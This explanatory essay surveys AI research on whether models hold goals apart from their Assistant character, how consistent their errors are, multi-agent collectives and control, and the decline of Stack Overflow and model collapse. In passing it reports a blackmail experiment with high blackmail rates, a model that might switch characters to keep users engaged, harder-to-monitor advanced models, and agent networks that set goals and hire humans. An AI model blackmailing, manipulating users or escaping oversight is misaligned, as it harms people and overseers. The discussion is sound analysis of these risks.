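Marks and colleagues don't know whether a model has aims of its own, apart from those of the Assistant, the character it plays. At one extreme of the views they describe, the model is like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and might one day take it off. Between these is a model with a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. If developers trained it to keep users engaged, for example, it might switch to whichever character kept a given user talking, even if none of the characters had that aim.

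There is good reason to expect the characters to account for most of the behaviour, because pretraining already produces models of people who pursue goals. Later training can reach its target by adapting one of them, much as evolution turned the same forelimb into arms, wings and flippers. But goal pursuit doesn't have to come from characters. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate. More training after pretraining leaves more room for something similar in language models. Marks and colleagues say this training grew substantially in 2025, but their impression is that the character account didn't get worse at predicting behaviour.

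One of their experiments found that the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to come from a user. They wrote an unfinished message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask for a sum about dice if it lands heads or for help with a mass poisoning if it lands tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the message, in effect reporting how the coin landed. It gave heads a probability of 88 percent and tails 1 percent. In many variants of the test it favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, whereas the same model before its later training usually rated the two outcomes about equally. This could mean that a character is writing everyone's lines, or that the preference now belongs to the model as a whole, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

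### Consistent errors and random ones

Characters and shoggoths both have fairly stable aims. In their January 2026 study *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues ask whether stable aims are behind AI failures at all. A model might fail because it steadily pursues the wrong goal, or because its behaviour doesn't consistently pursue any goal. Only the first kind fits the classic stories about dangerous agents.

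To separate the two, the researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when the mistakes cancel out on average.

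One version of the calculation uses the Brier score. Suppose a question has four options and A is right. Each answer is represented by four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error of an answer is its squared distance from the right one, so it is 0 for A and 2 for anything else. A model that chooses A in 40 percent of attempts and B in 60 percent has an average error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), which differs from (1, 0, 0, 0) by 0.6 in two places, so bias² is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The remaining 0.48, or 40 percent of the error, is variance.

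| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The models in the two middle rows are right equally often, but the one whose wrong answers are always B errs more consistently than the one whose wrong answers vary.

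Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because hard questions take longer, but even on the same question, long attempts were more incoherent than short ones, though about as accurate. When asked an open question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 answered differently nearly every time.

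Size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were about as random as those of smaller models or more so, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their systematic error (bias) fell much faster than their random error (variance).

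Combining attempts reduces the random part of a model's error. If its answers have a bias² of 0.72 and a variance of 0.48, averaging eight independent attempts leaves the bias unchanged and cuts the variance to 0.06, so error-incoherence drops from 40 to 8 percent. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The claim about accidents is plausible, and people who worry only about scheming machines should take it seriously, but the claim about goals is a much weaker inference.

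The last row of the table shows one problem with the measure. The model in that row has a single fault, choosing B, but because it does so in only 10 percent of attempts, the measure counts 90 percent of its error as randomness. In general, if a model chooses one particular wrong option with probability q and is otherwise right, its error-incoherence on the Brier version is 1 − q. If blackmail is treated as the only wrong option in the blackmail experiment, a model that blackmails in 96 percent of runs scores 4 percent. If training cut the rate to 5 percent, the model would score 95 percent, although each remaining case could be just as deliberate. A rising score can therefore mean that a harmful tendency has become rarer, and doesn't show that it has become aimless.

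The measure also compares separate attempts at a task, so a model could appear unpredictable even if it adopted a different goal in each run and pursued it competently until the run ended. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to check whether the steps within each run served a common goal. The freelance projects suggest that they often do, at least when the client sets the goal.

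The choice of tasks also matters. Most of the tests were exam questions or programs with automatic checks, because bias is well defined only when there is a right answer. On such tasks, what the developers rewarded is nearly the same as what they wanted. Hägele and colleagues point this out, and worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would account for most of the error as models improve, because the other sources of error shrink. The finding that small networks learned their destination first is reassuring only if somebody gave them the right one. Emergent misalignment shows that training on a narrow set of bad examples can produce a lasting tendency that nobody intended.

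If an employer leaves an agent logged in overnight, whether anyone catches a bad run in time matters more to them than what caused it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee.

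## Groups of people and AI systems as a collective intelligence

An employer who leaves an AI agent running overnight takes people out of the process. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks engineers make a basic mistake when they build AI to work apart from people in this way. In a November 2025 talk at Harvard, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. Like DeLong, he thinks groups have abilities that their members lack. But he sees superintelligence as a set of working relationships, which he wants AI to extend, while DeLong often treats it as a store of writing.

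Weyl argues that a digital system cut off from people is dangerous because it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable, and less useful because it isn't part of the work people do. His example is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Workers received selected information about the whole production process and their own part in it, which helped them improve that part. Nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, so someone had to decide which facts were likely to matter most.

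Weyl also stresses common knowledge, in which everybody knows a fact, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but until a child laughs, none of them knows that the others see it too. The Anthology framing is mostly about access to knowledge and leaves this out. If a million people privately asked a chatbot about the emperor, they could all get the right answer and still keep quiet. He prefers tools such as Polis, used in Taiwan, which shows people how posts fit into ideological clusters and what apparently opposed ideas have in common.

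The claim that separated systems are less useful has become harder to defend in some fields. Claude worked on the zeros of the zeta function for 54 hours without consulting outside sources, and AI agents now finish many freelance projects alone. The claim about danger is more plausible, but human participation doesn't make a system safe, since some corporations and states do great harm despite being full of people.

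Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, agrees with Weyl that humanity is already collectively superintelligent. In a book chapter, Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he calls individual humans only "smart-ish" and cites a study in which most people couldn't draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go. He regards pretrained models as distilled collective intelligence and AI as the latest of life's major transitions, in which independent units combine into a larger one, divide up the work, and develop new ways to store and pass on information.

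That comparison offers little reassurance that people would stay in control, because units that have joined a larger whole can no longer reproduce on their own, and a cell has no say in what the body does. Agüera y Arcas himself warns that dependency creates vulnerability. A nuclear explosion in space above the United States could destroy most of the country's electronics. This would not have been a catastrophe in 1924, but now it would cut off supplies and cause mass death.

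### Services instead of an agent

Weyl describes an attitude to AI more than a design. Six years earlier, the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a design called Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). In this model, superhuman ability belongs to a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, and one of those jobs is building new services. When somebody needs a service that doesn't exist, development systems work out what the person wants, build and test it, and improve it in use. The collection can therefore come to do anything that a single all-purpose agent could. AI can also speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself, so Good's intelligence explosion wouldn't need an ultraintelligent machine.

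Drexler applies this to a standard worry, that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He replies that developers would have no reason to treat cancer research as one task for one system. Separate systems would model cells, run experiments and compare proposals, while patients, doctors and regulators kept their oversight, with help from AI tools. Rival systems could look for flaws in each other's plans. He also expects competition to keep each system focused on its task, because a system that spends effort on anything else will lose to one that doesn't.

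LLMs have complicated this picture because a single model can now translate, write code and plan experiments, and often only a prompt and a harness restrict it to one job. Those restrictions are much easier to remove than the limits of a system that learned only one job.

Many buyers may also prefer a system that acts alone. Someone who wants money would rather have software that earns it unsupervised than services she has to direct, and a company that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Drexler accepts this for decisions that must be made fast, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. He argues that strategic decisions are different because they allow more time and mistakes are more serious. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, from which a person can choose quickly. He therefore expects senior decision makers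 to keep their authority and stay competitive.

This is convincing for decisions made by a general or a chief executive, but less so for the far more numerous decisions made below them. OpenAI's agents run for 46 hours per researcher per day, so a researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking the agents' work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Human influence can therefore shrink a great deal even if people keep making the strategic decisions.

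Drexler thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it. He describes agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, as a particularly difficult problem. He hopes that powerful services will arrive first and help people defend themselves.

His later essay *Large Knowledge Models* (Drexler, 2025) proposes a service that would be much more like a library than an LLM is. An LLM's knowledge is spread across its parameters, so nobody can cleanly delete a single fact or attach a source to it. A large knowledge model would hold its knowledge in separate entries outside the LLM. Each entry would be a list of numbers that encodes a meaning independently of any language, with a record of its sources and the reasoning behind it. People could add, correct or remove entries without retraining anything, and an LLM would consult them when it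 answered a question. This design would record the origin of each entry from the start, whereas the tracing studies had to estimate afterwards where an answer came from.

Drexler expects several competing stores, which would record who claims what and on what evidence instead of just presenting claims as fact. He calls them tools for expanding human abilities, "not autonomous entities". That description fits the stores themselves, but an autonomous agent could consult one as easily as a person could. Drexler accepts that better knowledge would also speed up job losses and improve military technology, but he is betting that people who understand their options better will, on the whole, choose better ones.

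### An argument inside one model

Drexler's services are separate systems, but something like a group may also form within a single model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to several ordinary chat models and to two models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They then used another AI model to search the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer or a switch to a different point of view.

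The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated questions and answered them 34.5 percentage points more often than DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, and changed perspective 21.3 points more often. Both figures are adjusted for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 broke off to point out that it was using the wrong starting compound, while DeepSeek-V3 continued without interruption to a wrong answer.

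The judging model also divided the reasoning among distinct "perspectives". It found seven in the reasoning about how to rewrite one sentence, including one that proposed alternatives and one that objected when a proposal added a new idea. To test the judge, the researchers gave it 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86, and it assigned words to the right person 82 percent of the time with two speakers and 69 percent with four. The judge can therefore tell real speakers apart fairly well, but this doesn't establish that a model's reasoning contains distinct speakers.

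A further experiment tested whether the conversation helps. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that is active on expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They strengthened or reversed this feature while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

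The doubling in accuracy may have more to do with surprise than with conversation. When the researchers strengthened randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy rose only about 4 points more than when they strengthened random features of other kinds. People often say "Oh!" when they have noticed a mistake, and strengthening the feature that doubled accuracy did make the model check its work more. People also check their work when they are alone, so this checking need not involve a conversation. The researchers estimate that checking and similar strategies account for a little over a fifth of the gain, which leaves most of it unexplained.

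Kim and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent in 250 steps. Its output also began to include self-questioning and self-contradiction, though the reward did not favour either. The researchers then compared models first trained on dialogues with models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of training with rewards, the dialogue-trained models scored 38 percent and the monologue-trained models 28 percent. With a different small model, the gap was wider, at 40 to 18 percent after 150 steps.

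These experiments give good evidence that a conversational style helps small models learn simple tasks. They are weaker evidence about the strongest models, and the earlier finding that strings of dots can replace written reasoning suggests that a model doesn't always need to write out an argument. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Either way, the model presumably learned how people argue from human text, and training kept the habit because it led to right answers. The voices share one set of parameters, so they can correct each other's mistakes but can't contribute anything the model never learned.

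### A social intelligence explosion

The sociologist James Evans, who worked on this study, also co-wrote the 2025 *Science* article that denied that large models were agents. A year later, he was writing about a world with trillions of agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the usual picture of a single mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. In their account, every earlier leap in intelligence created a new social unit, through larger primate groups, language or writing. A Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so the system was in effect more intelligent than he was.

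They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and later trillions. One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results. Each copy could do the same with its own part.

This changes how AI would have to be controlled. Training a model on human ratings resembles a parent correcting a child, and Evans and colleagues doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose institutions with fixed roles, like a courtroom, which works because everyone knows what a judge and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software, and a court's AI could check whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards.

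Several auditors of this kind are more useful than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three AI auditors misses 20 percent of violations. If their errors are independent, together they will miss only 0.8 percent. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, together they will miss 20 percent, the same as one auditor alone.

Past leaps in human intelligence were social, but the groups consisted entirely of people, so we can't learn from history who would direct a group made up mostly of machines. With a trillion agents, there would be 125 for every person. Evans and colleagues write that humans remain in the loop, but they describe this more as part of their vision than as something a particular mechanism would guarantee. A social intelligence explosion could also be as fast as the one Good imagined.

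### Groups made mostly of machines

Researchers at Google DeepMind have examined what happens as the human share of such a group shrinks. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent takes an order for a financial report and asks a second to find company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first puts the results together. The group can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone. This arrangement saves money because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs.

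Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, include such groups among four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Their co-authors include Legg and Hutter, whose intelligence score inspired the paper's definitions. The paper counts a system as superintelligent only if, on virtually any task, it outdoes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and does so at least ten times faster. For 20,000 experts, that means outdoing 200,000 years of skilled work within a year. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence and have it do the task.

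This definition doesn't require humanity to outperform itself, as Bostrom's seemed to. It also explains why Weyl can say that superintelligence is thousands of years old while AI companies still talk of building it. Weyl compares a corporation with one person, whereas Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform something like a large corporation.

Large groups of AI agents already exist. The agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem ran for a combined total of about 880,000 hours, as many as 440 people work in a year. But Genewein and colleagues note that today's AI groups often gain from working in parallel, not from real specialisation. They write that it is an open question whether many copies of one model can achieve more together than parallel work alone would explain. How much of DeLong's account of human success applies to machines depends on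 the answer.

### When a group has a goal of its own

Both DeepMind papers say that an intelligence made of many parts can have goals, and so can be dangerous in the way the Agent framing describes. They draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group such as a company can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members.

For example, three AI agents must decide whether their firm should buy a competitor. All agree that it should do so only if the price is fair and the purchase is legal.

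| | Is the price fair? | Is it legal? | Should the firm buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The agents reject the purchase by two to one if they vote on it directly, but the firm buys if they vote on each question separately and a program combines the answers. This outcome comes from the voting procedure, so a safety test of each agent wouldn't reveal it.

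The predictive definition of an agent also applies to groups. A network is an agent if the best short prediction of its behaviour is that it will do whatever raises its revenue, even if every member only reads filings or writes code. Drexler, who designed his services partly to avoid a single powerful agent, warned that linked services might start to behave like one without anybody intending it. He also noted that a system made of goal-directed parts need not pursue a single goal. Whether a particular group does depends on its structure, so we can't tell from the label "collective" alone.

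Including people in the group doesn't determine who controls it. Tomašev and colleagues describe a network in which AI agents set the objectives and hire human experts for narrow tasks or physical work. Such a network would satisfy a loose reading of Weyl's demand that AI stay connected to people. But like the Sumerian scribe, each person would do a small job for a system whose purpose they might not know.

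A group like this could also be hard to notice. Developers can test a single model before releasing it, but a network may gain abilities gradually as members join, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. When something goes wrong, responsibility may be spread across so many agents and owners that nobody can trace it.

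They propose four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market rules would separate agents from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and people would verify outputs before they affected the outside world. This verification would restore some of the human feedback that Weyl wants, but the people doing it would be as short of time as the researcher with ten minutes for each hour of agents' work. If a network produces results faster than people can read them, it must either wait and lose much of its advantage, or rely on approval from people who haven't properly checked the results.

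## What chatbots do to the supply of shared knowledge

DeLong and Weyl both attribute what groups can do to people sharing what they know. Chatbots could weaken that habit. A programmer who asks a chatbot about an error message gets an answer that nobody else can find later. If AI draws on a common store of knowledge, even an AI without goals could lead people to stop adding to that store, or could make its contents more alike.

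### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

The best-documented case is Stack Overflow, a website for programmers that opened in 2008. Anyone could post a question and tag it with, for example, the name of a programming language. Strangers wrote answers, readers voted on them, and the person who asked could mark one as accepted. Good answers raised their authors' standing on the site. The exchange stayed public, so it could help someone who had the same problem years later.

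The site relied on a small core of volunteers. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) examined 926,739 people who posted in the year before ChatGPT's release. About 95 percent posted fewer than ten times. Only 2.2 percent, or about 20,000 people, were regulars who mostly answered other people's questions.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000 within six months. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much of this drop was due to ChatGPT by comparing Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had trouble accessing ChatGPT. The other two were forums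 for mathematics, where ChatGPT was still bad at advanced problems.

The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that Stack Overflow would otherwise have moved in step with the comparison sites. If posts on those sites had fallen by 11 percent over the same months, Stack Overflow, which kept 67 percent of its posts, would show a relative fall of 25 percent (0.67/0.89 = 0.75). This matches the estimate for the end of the six months. The average over the whole period was 15 percent, because people took up ChatGPT gradually. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25 percent as a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some posts away from the comparison sites too.

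The loss included good questions as well as poor ones. Posts received about as many votes as before, and novices and experts reduced their posting to a similar degree. Posting fell most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most training text.

The decline then continued far beyond the period of that study. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

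| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had more time to delete older ones, so the true fall is probably steeper. Other counts differ in detail. For example, *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 25,566 questions for December 2024.

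### Other explanations for the decline

The table also shows that the number of questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates the decline to 2014, when moderators began to close questions faster and the site came to feel unwelcoming. Questions surged when the pandemic began, then fell faster from June 2020. Relations between the company and its volunteers were also poor. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) examines the moderators' strike of 2023, which followed years of grievances. Pang and colleagues call AI an accelerant of the decline but not its sole cause.

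These explanations show why the site shrank but not why it collapsed so quickly. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of weekly posts fell by about 7,000 a year. At that pace, Stack Overflow would still have received more than 30,000 posts a week in September 2026, but it received 969 questions in the whole month. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents to the site's annual developer survey who said they used AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025. The decline may also have reinforced itself, because volunteers who see fewer interesting questions have less reason to visit, and questions then take longer to get answered.

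Forums where people come for company as well as answers have held up better. Pang and colleagues cite *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, a comparison with Reddit that found the site's discussion groups more resilient.

### What people stopped writing down

The loss would matter less if chatbots had taken over only the easy questions. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions from the years around ChatGPT's release. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 percent to 6.7 percent in three years, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. They conclude that easy knowledge erodes first and complex knowledge persists.

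But these are shares of a collapsing total. If we apply them to the whole site, advanced questions fell by 86 percent, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025, and basic questions fell by more than 99 percent.

Findings differ on which users left. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which those with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that newer users left and experienced ones stayed. These findings could both be true at different times, if beginners stopped asking questions first and experts then left because they had few people to help.

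The company says the critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the loss of it. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), it points out that its archive helps train AI models, so programmers still benefit from it without visiting. It also says developers come to the site to check what an AI has told them. This is a fair description of the old answers, but it leaves out the new ones that nobody is writing, which are needed because advice about software goes out of date with each new version.

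Something similar may be happening on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. *Coding Alone?* followed individuals there and found that a person's output had become a weaker predictor of how much they took part in public reviews and discussions. People can now produce more without leaving a public record of how they did it.

Wikipedia's human page views between March and August 2025 were 8 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). This count depends on telling people from bots, which is getting harder. A surge of visits that seemed to come from Brazil turned out to be from bots. Pew Research Center puts bot visits at more than 88 billion in 2025, or about 240 million a day, compared with an average of 508 million human views a day over the past decade.

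The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, worries that the fall in reading will eventually cause a fall in writing, because it recruits new volunteers and donors from its readers, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Stack Overflow lost writers directly, because people ask a chatbot instead of posting a question.

### How rare things vanish

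As people write less, more text comes from models, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models. Training on the output of earlier models can lead to a gradual loss of quality called model collapse.

Suppose a collection holds 100 descriptions of birds: 90 of sparrows, 9 of kestrels and 1 of a hoopoe. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new descriptions, choosing the bird for each at random in those proportions. The next model trains only on the new descriptions. Each has a 99 percent chance of describing another bird, so the chance that none describes a hoopoe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, no later model can recover the hoopoe, because its training text never mentions one. If the hoopoe survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round.

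| Generations of models | Chance that the hoopoe has vanished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

Even the kestrels have about a one in five chance of vanishing within ten generations. The loss in this example comes from sampling alone, without any model making a mistake. A model that favours common answers would lose the rare birds sooner.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported the effect in language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping a tenth of the original articles in each round's training data prevented most of the damage.

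*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) objects that nobody is likely to throw the human text away. If each model trains on the original 100 bird descriptions plus everything written since, the hoopoe can't vanish. The paper works this out for a simple statistical model that fits a line to noisy data. When each generation replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so after ten rounds the error is ten times that of the first. When the data accumulate, the total is at most

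1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the first round's error, a sum that never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with language models agreed that accumulation prevents collapse.

Even with accumulation, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes, a model trained on the growing mixture can still do worse than one trained only on human data, because the generated portion keeps getting larger. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains another remedy, which is to add fresh human data in every round. This requires people to keep writing, since an archive of old posts can preserve descriptions of the hoopoe but has none of a bird discovered last year.

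### Better stories that resemble each other

People who keep writing can still produce more similar work if they all take advice from the same few models. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this with short stories in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). Some of their roughly 300 writers worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Readers who didn't know which stories were AI-assisted rated those stories as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most. But the assisted stories were more similar to one another than the unassisted ones were.

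Each writer therefore had a good reason to accept the help, but readers ended up with a narrower choice. The experiment gave everybody ideas from the same model, so it did not show whether using a variety of models would solve the problem.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended requests to dozens of models and found that each model repeated itself and that different models gave similar answers. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time nearly all compared it to a river or a weaver. If a model is a lossy summary of its training text, we would expect models trained on similar text to agree on what is typical.

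Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined three of the study's main results. They found that the metaphors don't fall into two groups. They also objected that the study measured sameness by comparing answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a soup recipe, even if different poets wrote them. With a stricter comparison, much of the sameness disappeared but some remained. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so the remedy doesn't have to involve retraining the models.

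Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. To judge the effect on shared knowledge, we need to compare what people write with AI to what they would have written without it. Doshi and Hauser made that comparison, but only for very short stories and with a model that is now old. A remedy that depends on the prompt will help only if people use it, and someone who is happy with her story has no reason to ask for a more unusual one.

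### A model of knowledge collapse

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar modeled this conflict between private and shared benefits mathematically in *AI, human cognition and knowledge collapse* (2026). In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. Someone who works to understand her situation also adds a little to general knowledge, much as a programmer who puzzled over her own error used to leave a public thread behind. AI agents give her good advice about her situation, so she makes less effort and contributes less. She has no reason to take the lost contribution into account, because nearly all of the loss falls on other people.

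A collapse is possible because the two kinds of knowledge also depend on each other. Effort is more worthwhile when there is plenty of general knowledge to combine it with. As the stock of general knowledge shrinks, effort becomes less worthwhile, and the stock shrinks further.

A toy version with invented numbers shows the tipping point. Let K be the stock of general knowledge, which starts at 100, and suppose a tenth of it goes out of date every year. If people make an effort, they add 10 a year, and K stays at 100. Effort costs them 20 and brings them a benefit of

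K × (1 − a)

where a is the share of the benefit that AI can supply without any effort on their part. With no AI, effort is worth 100, and with a at 0.7, it is worth 30, so people keep learning and have good advice as well. With a at 0.85, it is worth only 15, and they stop. K then falls to 90, 81 and so on, and after 16 years it is below 20. By that time, switching the AI off wouldn't help, because effort would no longer be worth its cost even without AI.

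Better AI can therefore benefit people for a while but leave them worse off later. In the original model, a collapse happens only if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people's effort responds strongly to it.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model's assumptions and remedies. The outcome depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which nobody has measured. Past alarms about new technology and the mind are another reason for caution. The model also implies that it could be best to limit the accuracy of AI advice, which is politically unrealistic. The paper instead recommends strengthening the ways people pool knowledge they have checked.

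Its most important objection is that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against that assumption, since they settled questions of interest to every mathematician. But they don't remove the danger in fields where AI gives good advice and discovers little. Stack Overflow fits the first half of the mechanism well, because people stopped contributing once they could get private advice. It doesn't yet show that the shrinking stock of shared knowledge makes everyone's decisions worse, which is the second half.

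### Who gains access

The same tools let more people use existing shared knowledge. Stack Overflow could be harsh to beginners, whereas a chatbot answers at once and never closes a question as a duplicate. This is a large improvement for people who have no expert to ask. In the 2025 research on cover letters, the people who had been worst at the task gained the most from AI help.

Getting an answer from a chatbot doesn't guarantee that other people will accept it. Kim, Vitale and colleagues followed Stack Overflow users who had mostly asked questions before ChatGPT. In the year after its release, these users posted more answers, and their answers became more like ChatGPT's, but the people asking the questions accepted a smaller share of them. Regular answerers posted less, and a larger share of their answers was accepted. Today's models would probably give beginners better answers to post,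 but wouldn't necessarily help them recognise a wrong one.

Translation could widen access further. English accounts for about half of all Wikipedia views. Hindi is the third most spoken language, but Pew finds that its Wikipedia ranks only 25th in views. A chatbot can answer a question in Hindi using what it learned from English, and the tracing studies found that larger models carry more over from one language to another. Han and colleagues note that models perform worse in languages with little written text, so the people who most need this benefit will probably get the least from it.

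The best evidence for links between distant fields comes from mathematics. The proof of the weak Riemann hypothesis, for example, borrowed techniques from work on a different problem. A library could have held the work on both problems for decades without anyone connecting them. But people may be making somewhat fewer such links on their own. *Coding Alone?* found that contacts across projects and with new people declined on GitHub, though less than other public activity.

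### Can AI replenish the store itself?

A system that learns by trial and error depends less on what people write. An agent can install new software, run it and read the error messages without waiting for somebody to post a solution. KIberblick calls it an open question whether documentation and code can replace the missing threads, but an agent can also test its own guesses, which nobody can do just by reading an old thread.

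Checking also protects against one form of model collapse. AlphaProof learned from 100 million proofs that it had generated itself, but a proof checker rejected the invalid ones, so errors didn't pass from one round to the next. A checker is less help against the loss of variety. It could reject a false description of a hoopoe, but it wouldn't detect that descriptions of hoopoes were missing. Yue and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in models trained with a checker.

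Much useful knowledge can't be checked independently. Only patients can report that a drug makes them dizzy, and only residents know that a road floods every spring. If they tell a chatbot instead of a public forum, other people can't read what they said.

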